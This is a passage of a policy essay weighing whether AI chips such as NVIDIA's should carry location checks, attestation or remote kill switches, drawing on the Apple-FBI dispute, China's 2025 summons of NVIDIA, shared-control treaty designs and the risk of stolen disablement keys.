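Polls taken during the dispute gave Apple little reason to think refusing was popular. In February 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. Even iPhone owners leaned towards the FBI, by 47 percent to 43. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 46 percent agreed with Apple's position and 35 percent disagreed. Differences in how the pollsters worded their questions probably explain such a large gap within a week.

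Neither poll measured what people would buy. Someone could want Apple to open a dead terrorist's phone and still prefer to own one that nobody else could open, or could side with Apple and still buy the cheapest phone available. The polls are weak evidence that buyers care whether Apple can unlock phones, and no evidence that they would switch brands over it.

Apple's sales figures also show no clear gain or loss of customers from the refusal. It sold about 51 million iPhones in the first three months of 2016, 16 percent fewer than a year earlier and the first year-on-year fall since the iPhone's launch. But the dispute began halfway through that quarter, and sales a year earlier had been unusually high because many people were buying the first large-screen iPhones.

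The best-known estimates of what companies lose when customers stop trusting them come from another industry, cloud computing. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about how the agency obtained data from American internet companies. That August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. An analyst at Forrester Research thought the loss might reach $180 billion.

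These forecasts rested on guesses about how many foreign customers would leave. The think tank drew on a survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest American provider, still rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. It might have risen faster without the leaks, but nobody has shown by how much.

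Individual decisions are better evidence than the totals. In 2014 the German government announced that it would end a contract with Verizon, an American telephone company, citing the leaks. Most ordinary customers did not switch suppliers, but a government has secrets to protect from other governments and can afford to pay more for a supplier it trusts.

### Chip buyers

The first premise is probably truer of chips than of phones, at least for remote disablement. Most iPhone owners will never have a phone that the FBI wants to open, but every data centre operator worries about downtime, and a chip that somebody else can stop adds another possible cause. The premise fails for attestation, which some customers pay for. Location checks fall in between, since they don't interrupt anyone's work but do reveal to an outsider where the machines are.

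Chip buyers would also be quicker than Apple's customers to notice a built-in remote control. Apple sells to hundreds of millions of people who learn about security from the news or not at all, while NVIDIA depends on a few very large customers with engineers who examine what they buy. NVIDIA (2026) reported that one direct customer accounted for 16 percent of its revenue, or about $15 billion, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The largest cloud companies accounted for more than half of its data centre revenue. Some of NVIDIA's direct customers are distributors and server makers, so the company behind that 16 percent may not be the one that runs the chips, but a customer of that size can still ask hard questions and expect answers.

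Many of the largest chip buyers are American, so they have less reason to object to the proposed controls, which are meant for chips that leave the United States. A foreign bank or defence ministry has more to fear from an American off switch than Microsoft does, but buys far fewer chips.

The third premise is much weaker for chips, because demand exceeds supply. In November 2025, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "the clouds are sold out" (*Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). NVIDIA still reported supply constraints in its filing for July 2026, even though its revenue had more than doubled in a year. A buyer who turns down a tracked chip may have to wait a long time for another.

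Scarcity also changes the fourth premise, because losing a sale costs NVIDIA almost nothing if another customer is waiting for the same chips. If NVIDIA instead makes fewer chips, losing $1 billion in sales reduces its gross profit by roughly $750 million, since it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of making its products.

*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". A seller with many competitors and plenty of unsold stock would be unlikely to impose such a condition on its customers.

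Chip shortages are temporary, however, and governments plan further ahead than a cloud company with customers waiting. Fortune (2025) describes Jensen Huang's long-standing complaint that American export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives. A kill switch could have the same effect in friendlier countries by giving their governments a reason to fund their own chips. The effect would take years to show up in NVIDIA's sales. This is the most serious version of the company's warning that remote controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and the hardest to test.

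A chipmaker has a commercial motive that Apple did not have, because tracking would prevent some sales to smugglers' middlemen. NVIDIA gets paid for those chips even if it does not know where they are going, and given the scale of smuggling into China, the sales are worth a lot of money. Nothing shows that this motive drove NVIDIA's opposition, and in a shortage the company could sell the chips to someone else. But when a chipmaker says that tracking would drive away customers, it is reasonable to ask whether they include smugglers' middlemen.

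### China's summons of NVIDIA

China provides the nearest thing to a test of whether fear of remote controls reduces a chipmaker's sales. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

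The regulator based its public case on American sources. It noted that members of Congress wanted tracking in exported chips, and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down. It published no technical findings of its own. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

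China's summons of NVIDIA had little legal force. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), and the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. NVIDIA had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. China opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023 and failed the company within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and private companies became wary of buying them.

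Chinese officials were already warning about foreign chips before the summons. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wrote that some foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and recommended Chinese chips for sensitive jobs. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location verification. After the summons, Chinese authorities turned to NVIDIA's customers. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that by 12 August the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work.

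The table lists these events alongside NVIDIA's sales of the chips Washington allowed it to sell in China. The H200, in the last two rows, is more powerful than the H20.

| Quarter ending | American policy | Chinese policy | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 sales legal until April, then only with a licence | No public campaign against the H20 | About $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | Sales blocked until a reversal in July | First warning about foreign chips on 21 July | None to China |
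| October 2025 | Sales possible again | Summons on 31 July, then notices to companies | About $50 million |
| July 2026 | H200 licences for named customers | Limits on H200 imports | Less than $0.9 billion |
| October 2026 | The same | Limits still in place, with some imports allowed | $2.4 billion |

The first collapse in H20 sales to China resulted entirely from the US licence requirement, not from distrust. NVIDIA (2025) reported no H20 sales to China in a quarter that ended four days before the summons. The requirement also led the company to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer expected to use.

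The summons could have reduced sales in the following quarter, when they should have recovered. NVIDIA had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, but Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized". She blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". She didn't mention backdoors, though "geopolitical issues" could include them, as well as the Trump administration's demand for 15 percent of H20 revenue.

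China had reasons besides security to reject the H20 chip. Two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly called it outdated and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, the leading Chinese rival. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply. For a government trying to build up Huawei, those remarks were reason enough to reject the chip, even without a security concern.

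In September 2025, six weeks after the summons, China's competition regulator reached a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them weaker chips, as American export rules required. Its complaint was nearly the opposite of that of the other agency, which was suspicious of NVIDIA's chips. Agencies can disagree, but both complaints were useful to a government that wanted bargaining power over NVIDIA.

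The H200 is a further test because Washington approved it and many Chinese companies wanted it. NVIDIA told investors that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that the company had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Several big internet companies still obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) adds that the company left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast.

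If the Chinese government had firmly believed that these chips had an American off switch, it would probably not have let its largest internet companies install tens of thousands of them. The licences required each H200 to pass through the United States for inspection before delivery, which would have given American agencies a chance to tamper with it. But the notices of August 2025 were strictest for government and security work, as one would expect if officials sincerely feared sabotage. The fear was probably real but less important than industrial policy, though sales figures cannot show exactly how much each mattered.

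The episode partly weakens the business argument for refusing. NVIDIA had not agreed to build a kill switch. It denied having one on the day of the summons and published a long statement against the idea the following week, but orders for its chips still didn't come. Chinese officials were reacting to what Washington might make NVIDIA do, so the company could not reassure them by refusing on its own. It also had to stop Congress from requiring one by law, which helps explain why it argued so publicly.

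Chinese commentators made the same prediction about trust as NVIDIA. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports their view that proof of a backdoor would deal a "huge blow" to the company's global business. One of them advises China's industry ministry, which would like customers everywhere to consider other suppliers, so this claim also comes from an interested party. It is still plausible, because proof of a secret control would do far more damage than a public rule that every buyer knew about in advance.

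### A rule that binds every seller

Much of the commercial danger comes from being the first chipmaker to add remote controls. If NVIDIA alone added location checks, a customer who disliked them could buy from AMD. If a law required both companies to add them, switching to AMD would no longer help, and the customer would have to accept the checks, buy a Chinese chip or do without.

How much a law covering all American chipmakers would help them depends on how good their foreign competitors' chips are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of foreign buyers would rather have an AMD chip than a tracked NVIDIA chip, but only 2 percent would rather have a Huawei chip. A law requiring tracking in both American companies' chips would then cut NVIDIA's loss from 10 percent of those buyers to 2 percent, though the 2 percent would grow as Huawei's chips improved. The law would help much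 less in China, where Huawei is already strong and the government favours it.

The Chip Security Act would be a rule of this kind, since it covers exported data centre chips whichever American company sells them. NVIDIA's November decision to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign neoclouds applied only to NVIDIA's own customers, so it put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. NVIDIA accepted this voluntarily, which is some evidence that it expected to lose few sales, though it may have been willing to lose more than usual because Huang was about to testify.

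In 2016, Apple had a commercial reason to oppose even a law that bound every phone maker. Pym's order applied to Apple alone, so customers who wanted a phone that no court could open might have looked elsewhere. A general law would have removed that disadvantage, but it would also have removed a selling point, because Apple could no longer have advertised that it was "unlike our competitors." NVIDIA, by contrast, sells speed, and a general rule on tracking would not reduce its lead.

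### Tracking as a way to win a licence

A tracking feature can also bring in sales if it persuades officials to allow them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw an unusually high risk of diversion. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, the head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia. He complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork. But if promising to install NVIDIA's tool would get his customers approved, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

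If Washington refused the licence, Rudometkin's customers could not buy untracked NVIDIA chips instead. The tool costs them nothing to buy and might get them chips they would otherwise be denied. He is only one reseller, and he spoke on the day of the announcement, before anyone knew whether officials would reward the use of the tool. His reasoning would still apply to most honest buyers in those five countries.

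The same location check can help NVIDIA in Malaysia and hurt it in China. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten companies in China, but Beijing held up the imports. A location check might make American officials more willing to license a chip for China, but it would also give Chinese officials a better reason to keep it out.

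## Whether other governments would demand control of chips

Apple predicted that other governments would demand the tool the FBI wanted. This assumed that those governments would know about the tool and have power over Apple, and that Apple could neither claim it was unable to help nor easily refuse. For AI chips, these assumptions hold better for features that report on a chip than for a feature that stops it from working.

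### The premises applied to chips

Foreign governments already know about attestation and location checks, because NVIDIA advertises them and Congress has debated chip tracking in public. They would also know about a kill switch if Congress required one, though a secret kill switch might stay hidden until somebody used it.

Fewer governments have power over NVIDIA than had power over Apple in 2016. NVIDIA no longer counts on China for data centre sales, and while chips are scarce, it can sell whatever one country turns down to buyers elsewhere. Taiwan has more leverage because TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's advanced chips there, but Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons.

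But a government can put pressure on the data centre instead. Malaysia would struggle to order NVIDIA's engineers in California to do anything, but it could order a data centre in Johor to hand over its Fleet Intelligence reports. NVIDIA's ability to resist a government therefore does little to protect location data. It would do more to protect a disablement key, because the data centre wouldn't have a copy.

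Apple could tell other governments that the tool the FBI wanted did not exist. Chipmakers cannot say that about attestation, which they already sell, and NVIDIA can no longer say it about tools for locating chips, at least for the chips that Fleet Intelligence covers. NVIDIA can still say that its chips have no kill switch, but if it built one for the US government, it could no longer say that to any other government.

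A chipmaker that had obeyed Washington could still refuse other governments, and would have a better excuse than Apple would have had, because it could say that American export law forbade it to share the key. Washington would probably insist on refusal, since a foreign government that could shut down American-made chips might do so in American companies' data centres abroad. Washington would have less reason to keep location reports from a friendly country, and NVIDIA would look unreasonable if it told Malaysia that only Washington could know which chips were in Malaysian buildings.

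The demand most likely to spread is therefore the least harmful one. But Washington's protection has limits. It stopped pressing Britain over Apple's encryption once the British order covered only British users, and it might do the same for a government that sought power only over chips within its own borders.

### Reports to Washington

NVIDIA's new rule for foreign neoclouds will already produce some location reports for BIS, the American export-control agency. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that under the Chip Security Act, companies would receive the location data and alert officials only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit what Washington routinely sees but leave the data with companies that other governments can pressure. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.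 The body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. A foreign government would then have one obvious place to ask. BIS could refuse more easily than a company that wants to do business in that country. Anyone worried mainly about Apple's argument might therefore prefer the US government to hold the data, though most privacy advocates would want the opposite.

A data centre owner in Jakarta is likely to object more simply that American officials know where its machines are and may later want to do more than track them. The fear is reasonable. In its 2024 proposal for location checks, IAPS anticipated that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. American authorities have also tracked some shipments without telling the buyers, hiding devices in the packaging of Dell servers containing NVIDIA chips and, in another case, inside the servers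 themselves, according to a report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025).

This owner distrusts the chipmaker's home government, whereas Apple warned that a tool made for a government its customers might trust would reach one they didn't.

### Demands from a host country

Apple's fear is closest to coming true when the country where the chips are installed asks for the same data that Washington does. Malaysia has already shown an interest in where American chips go. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. But Malaysia was under American pressure to stop smuggling, and its rule binds exporters without requiring any feature to be built into the chips.

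Sharing a chip's location with the host government would usually do little harm, because the government can already send inspectors to the data centre and look up how much electricity it uses. But unless the chipmaker kept location data separate from Fleet Intelligence's usage figures, a host country that asked for "the same data" might get both, and the usage figures could help a local AI company compete.

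The government of the country where the chips are located might also ask for the power to stop them remotely. It would gain little, because it can already order the operator to switch the chips off, and cut the electricity if the operator refuses. The FBI had no such option with Farook's phone, which it held but couldn't read. A remote control would be quicker, though, and could stop one customer's chips without affecting the rest.

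A government's control over chips would be far more dangerous if it worked abroad. The government could then order NVIDIA to shut down the chips that an exiled newspaper was renting in another country. This is the closest equivalent for chips to what Apple feared. Licences for individual chips could limit each government's control to chips inside its borders, but the chipmaker would have to update its lists whenever chips moved and trust the location checks.

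### A rival's ban

A rival state might instead refuse chips that Washington can control. China's summons of NVIDIA over the H20 suggested it would do this, and it has since partly done so. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story citing two unnamed sources, reports that China told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

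The rule could apply to most new projects, since eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* says most large Chinese data centres have received some government money. The rule is weak evidence about remote controls in particular, because it covered AMD and Intel as well as NVIDIA and suited Beijing's industrial policy.

A ban of this kind costs the chipmaker sales, but it doesn't give another government access to anything. It also leaves the United States with no chips there to track or stop. American officials who want to keep advanced chips out of China may not mind that, but bans by friendlier countries would matter more. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that governments in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for alternatives as American chips come with more enforcement features. It predicts that European and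 Israeli chipmakers will benefit, though they would need chips good enough to replace NVIDIA's.

According to Transformer, the debates over tracking and backdoors are both ultimately about whether overseas customers trust NVIDIA. Some customers may well see a harmless feature as a sign that a harmful one will follow.

### Equipment that someone abroad can stop

Other industries already sell equipment that a company can shut down remotely. Four recent cases offer some evidence of how governments react, although the cases are less certain than people often suggest.

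In spring 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. According to CNN's story, republished by CTV News as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, they moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya and then found that somebody had locked it remotely. DW counts 27 stolen vehicles and notes that CNN relied on an unnamed source in the city. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, says the dealer, Agrotek, disabled the machines. The Drive notes that the reports never specified who did it, though people often say it was Deere.

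If the account is true, someone used a remote lock against thieves on behalf of the rightful owner, which is much more like erasing a stolen phone than obeying a government. The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to disable smuggled chips, but a smuggler has usually paid for the chips and has engineers ready to work on them. No other government is publicly known to have responded by asking Deere for the same power.

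Governments were more involved in the case of ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that both companies could disable TSMC's most sophisticated machines. American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. When the Dutch government asked ASML about the threat, the company reassured it, according to the Bangkok Post.

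Nobody has publicly demonstrated the switch, and all the details come from anonymous sources. But the American and Dutch governments were worried about what China might do with the machines, and the Dutch were apparently glad to hear that ASML could stop the machines remotely. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that governments value a remote stop, though in the reports no government asks for a switch of its own. The Dutch government could rely on ASML, a Dutch company, and the American government could rely on the Dutch as allies.

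In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where they had no outside signal. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through a Romanian SIM card to update software and diagnose faults, so it could "in theory" stop the bus. The Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. VDL's bus did not have the risk of being stopped remotely, because it could not receive software updates remotely.

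News reports sometimes dropped the qualification. Nordisk Bil wrote that the manufacturer could stop the buses remotely, while ScandAsia more carefully described a theoretical pathway that existed for maintenance. Yutong denied that anyone could control its buses from China, and electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) quotes the company's assurance about steering, braking and acceleration. That assurance doesn't quite address Ruter's concern about the power supply. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus.

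Ruter responded by reducing Yutong's access. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter would introduce stricter security requirements. Ruter also began developing firewalls and a way to delay updates so that its staff could inspect them first. The bus had only one outside connection, so it was easy to isolate. In Denmark, the operator Movia started reviewing its own risks. Neither operator is known to have asked Yutong for a stop button.

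A data centre could also use a firewall to block unwanted NVIDIA firmware, but that would not stop a licence from expiring. For a foreign buyer, an expiring licence is therefore a far worse threat than a channel for firmware updates.

In the fourth case, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the court during the "disconnecting" of Khan's account. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes a continuing dispute about who disconnected it. Microsoft's denial and Khan's loss of access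 can both be true, because Khan could have lost his account while the rest of the court kept its service.

Whoever disconnected Khan, American sanctions cut an official in the Netherlands off from an American product without a special kill switch. Russia also had a motive to cut him off, since it had put him on its wanted list in 2023, but it isn't publicly known to have asked Microsoft to do so. Europeans reacted by looking for replacements for American software. heise online's *Criminal Court* quotes critics who said, "We urgently need alternatives", and in October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

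In the bus and email cases, the people exposed to a foreign company's power tried to escape it, while in ASML's case, friendly governments wanted assurance that such power existed. The evidence is incomplete, because these reports would not show a secret demand to share the power. Still, the pattern makes sense, because most governments can already stop machines in their own countries but lack a defence against someone abroad stopping them. By contrast, police forces everywhere want to read phones in their own countries and often can't, which is why Britain made its own demand of Apple.

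### When governments agree to share control

Apple objected that other governments would demand whatever access it gave the FBI, but an international agreement to limit AI could work only if each government involved received reports from the chips. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a single AI model. If only the United States received the reports, China would have to take its word that American companies were obeying. Each government would accept the cap largely because it could check on the other.

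The reports should still contain only what the agreement needs, because a company's rivals could learn from anything more. But the objection that a second government will ask for access no longer makes sense. The important questions are who can trigger an action, whether one government can act alone, and what happens when a government leaves the agreement.

Nobody needs to force updates on chips that only report which rules are in force. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that operators could install new rules on such chips voluntarily, since each report would show whether they had. Chips that enforce the rules need something stronger, because an operator could skip an inconvenient update. Expiring licences would solve this, but an operator with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

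The most detailed proposals for sharing this power involve the FlexHEG, a proposed secure processor. Ammann explains in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that it could block computations that broke agreed rules. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it would accept a change to the rules only if certain key states, or a large majority of all participants, had signed it. No government could then rewrite the rules by pressuring the chipmaker, because the chipmaker's signature would not be enough.

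Joint approval can have opposite effects depending on what the parties have to approve. The table shows this for five governments.

| Rule | Fewest governments that can stop a chip | Fewest that can keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may send a stop command | 1 | 5 |
| All five must sign a stop command | 5 | 1 |
| All five must sign each licence | 1 | 5 |
| Any three may sign a licence | 3 | 3 |

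If all five governments must sign a chip's licence, any one of them can stop the chip by not signing. If each government had, say, an independent 2 percent chance a year of wrongly refusing, the owner would face a nearly 10 percent chance each year of having the chip wrongly stopped. Requiring all five to sign a stop command instead would protect owners well, but it would also let a cheating government veto any action against itself.

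Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider requiring either unanimous or supermajority approval from governments for new rules. They also propose a baseline set of rules, a kind of bill of rights, that chips could fall back on if governments cannot agree, so that a disagreement would not shut down everyone's data centres.

A voting rule is useless if one government has secretly built in a way around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could make its own security processor to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both processors, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices at random.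 If 1,000 devices had been doctored, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one, though they would still have to spot the flaw.

Requiring two processors to agree would prevent either bloc from secretly breaking the rules, but it might make chips easier to disable, since a fault or deliberate mismatch in one processor could lock the device. This is a serious weakness for a country whose main fear is that the United States could switch off its chips.

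Joint approval also protects the governments whose approval is required more than it protects others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and recommends requiring several major states to approve every rule. Malaysia might reasonably worry that those states would agree on rules that harm it.

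### Leaving the agreement

Treaties usually let a country leave after giving notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require 12 months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large AI data centre. Members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements the paper cites for comparison.

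A country that leaves an ordinary treaty keeps its equipment. The draft treaty mentions the option of putting locks in all new AI chips, so that the chips need several parties' approval to keep working. If a country left, the others could withhold approval of its licences, and its chips would stop working. Another option is to place important data centres in third countries, where the remaining members could seize or destroy them.

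Such measures would make an agreement harder to break, but they would also make governments less willing to join. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that those with too little freedom are more likely to cheat. He assumes in his analysis that the parties could not switch off each other's chips. A government that already suspects Washington of wanting an off switch would need a very good reason to accept one, even if several governments shared control of it.

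The locks could also hurt the countries that stay in the agreement. If all five governments have to sign each licence, one that leaves can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. An update could remove that government's key from the chips, but only if the agreement let the other four approve the update alone. They could do this easily if the rule required only three signatures.

No arrangement of keys would bind every country equally. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a state able to make its own advanced chips could gradually leave the arrangement by producing chips without the locks. A country that has to buy its chips from others would not have that option.

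## Whether remote controls would make chips a target

Apple predicted that criminals and foreign agents would go after the FBI's tool. In August 2025, NVIDIA made a similar prediction about kill switches, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared its statement to Apple's stand after San Bernardino. But attackers want different things from a phone than from a data centre, and what they would gain from an AI chip depends on which feature they take over.

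### What an attacker would gain

Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false reports in that chip's name, which harms whoever relies on them. In an export check, the regulator may believe that a smuggled chip is where it should be. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in confidential computing, the chip releases the keys for an encrypted session only after the attestation checks out. A dishonest operator who could forge the report might persuade a customer to send a secret AI model to an unprotected machine. The key NVIDIA uses to certify its chips would be far more valuable to a thief, who could use it to vouch for chips that don't exist, though neither key would let anyone stop a chip from working.

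Attackers might also want the location records. A chip's single reply to a location server places it only to within about 50 miles (80 km), according to the CAIS Action Fund, but a hostile state could use a full register of chips and addresses to choose data centres to sabotage in a war. The state could already find the largest ones from satellite pictures and their owners' announcements, so the register would mostly reveal small and secret ones. A smuggler who broke into the register could learn which chips the regulator had marked as missing. If a certified third party ran the location servers, as CSET recommends, thieves would have a single target.

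The danger of remote disablement depends on the design. If chips obey a direct stop command, a thief with the right key could stop every connected chip that accepts it. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that if chips instead need licences to run, a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, so even smuggled chips would keep running.

To stop licensed chips, an attacker would have to cut them off from the issuer or destroy every copy of the issuer's key. Destroying the key would be worse, because in Petrie's design the matching public key is permanently built into the chip's circuitry, so the chips would never work again without the issuer's key. Each chip's allowance also starts at zero whenever it powers on. A data centre that lost electricity while the issuer was offline couldn't restart its chips, even if they had days of allowance left when the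 power failed.

Apple was worried about confidentiality, while a kill switch mainly threatens availability, or whether machines work when people need them. Nobody can undo the theft of private messages, and the victim may never discover it, but engineers notice stopped chips at once and can usually get them running again. However, a thief with the tool the FBI wanted would have needed each victim's phone, whereas a stop command could reach thousands of chips over a network.

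The harm could also spread to people who have never heard of the chips. NVIDIA gave scanners and air-traffic radar as examples. These exaggerate the danger of the current proposals, which concern data centre chips, but a hospital may well depend on software that runs in a data centre.

Disablement could also threaten confidentiality. Petrie notes that his chips would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers when requesting licences, which might worry the operator of a data centre kept offline for security. Those 10 kilobytes could hold about 300 encryption keys, and an operator could not easily tell a stolen key from a random number.

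### An illustration with 100,000 chips

Nobody knows how likely the theft of a disablement key would be, so the figures here are invented to show how the risk behaves. Only the size of the fleet has a basis in fact: NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Suppose that all of them obeyed a direct stop command, that there was a 1 percent chance each year of somebody stealing the key and using it, and that the thief could stop 20 percent of the chips before engineers contained the problem. The average number of chips stopped per year would be:

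- 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 200

No actual year would look like this, because no chips would stop in 99 years out of 100, and 20,000 would stop in the other year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chips stopped if a theft happens | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 200 |
| Chance of theft falls to 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 |
| Chance of theft rises to 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
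| Share stopped falls to 0.1% | 100 | 1 |
| Share stopped rises to 100% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling any of the three assumptions doubles the average. The share of chips stopped matters most because it could vary most widely, from a hundred chips if an alarm goes off early to the whole fleet if the command takes effect within minutes. It also determines how bad an incident is, while the chance of theft affects only how often one happens. Designers can also do more about the share of chips stopped than about the other two assumptions.

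The calculation leaves out how long the chips stay off. If engineers restored all 20,000 chips in three days, the average loss would be 600 chip-days a year out of 36.5 million, or less than 0.002 percent. Data centres lose far more than that to ordinary faults. In 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s.

Meta's experience also shows that one faulty chip can interrupt a job running on thousands, so the share of chips stopped can understate the damage. An attacker can also choose when to act, and a hostile government that had stolen the key would probably save it for a crisis, when three days without computing would do far more harm than usual.

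Accidents might stop more chips than thieves do. Petrie proposes giving each chip as many as 10,000 small security circuits, each able to block an essential operation. The design is hard to bypass because a smuggler would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. But a single circuit that wrongly blocks its operation can ruin the chip's results. If each circuit had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, about 1 percent of chips would be affected each year, or 1,000 in this fleet. Petrie admits that flaws could block legitimate use, but expects chipmakers to control them with the methods they already use for other circuits.

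### The keys chipmakers already hold

In 2016 the government argued that if Apple could guard its signing key, it could guard the FBI's tool. The same argument applies to chipmakers. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes how the H100 checks its firmware at startup and runs only verified versions. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's signing key could write harmful firmware that the chips would accept.

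Attestation adds almost nothing to this danger on chips that already support it. Location checks add software, servers and records. The CAIS Action Fund says the checks would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That is probably true of a software update, but the new software could still have flaws and the records could still be stolen.

A stop command adds much more, even if the chipmaker guards its key as well as its firmware key. Data centre operators choose when to install firmware, and careful ones test it on a few machines first, so a malicious update might stop only a small share of chips before somebody noticed. A stop command has to work quickly and without the operator's agreement, or a smuggler could ignore it. In the illustration, a thief could be equally likely to steal either key, yet stop a hundred times as many chips with the stop key.

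Licensing has a different problem, because the issuer would have to use its key constantly. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day. Susan Landau warned in 2016 that routine unlocking would make Apple's signing process easier to abuse, and licensing would require signing far more often. Petrie recommends keeping the key inside specialised hardware, but that hardware would still have to sign licences around the clock.

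Attackers don't always need a chipmaker's signing key. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Google found in February 2025 that some AMD processors checked signed updates insecurely and could accept malicious ones, even though AMD had not lost its key. A new feature that relies on signatures adds another check that a chipmaker can get wrong.

### NVIDIA and its critics

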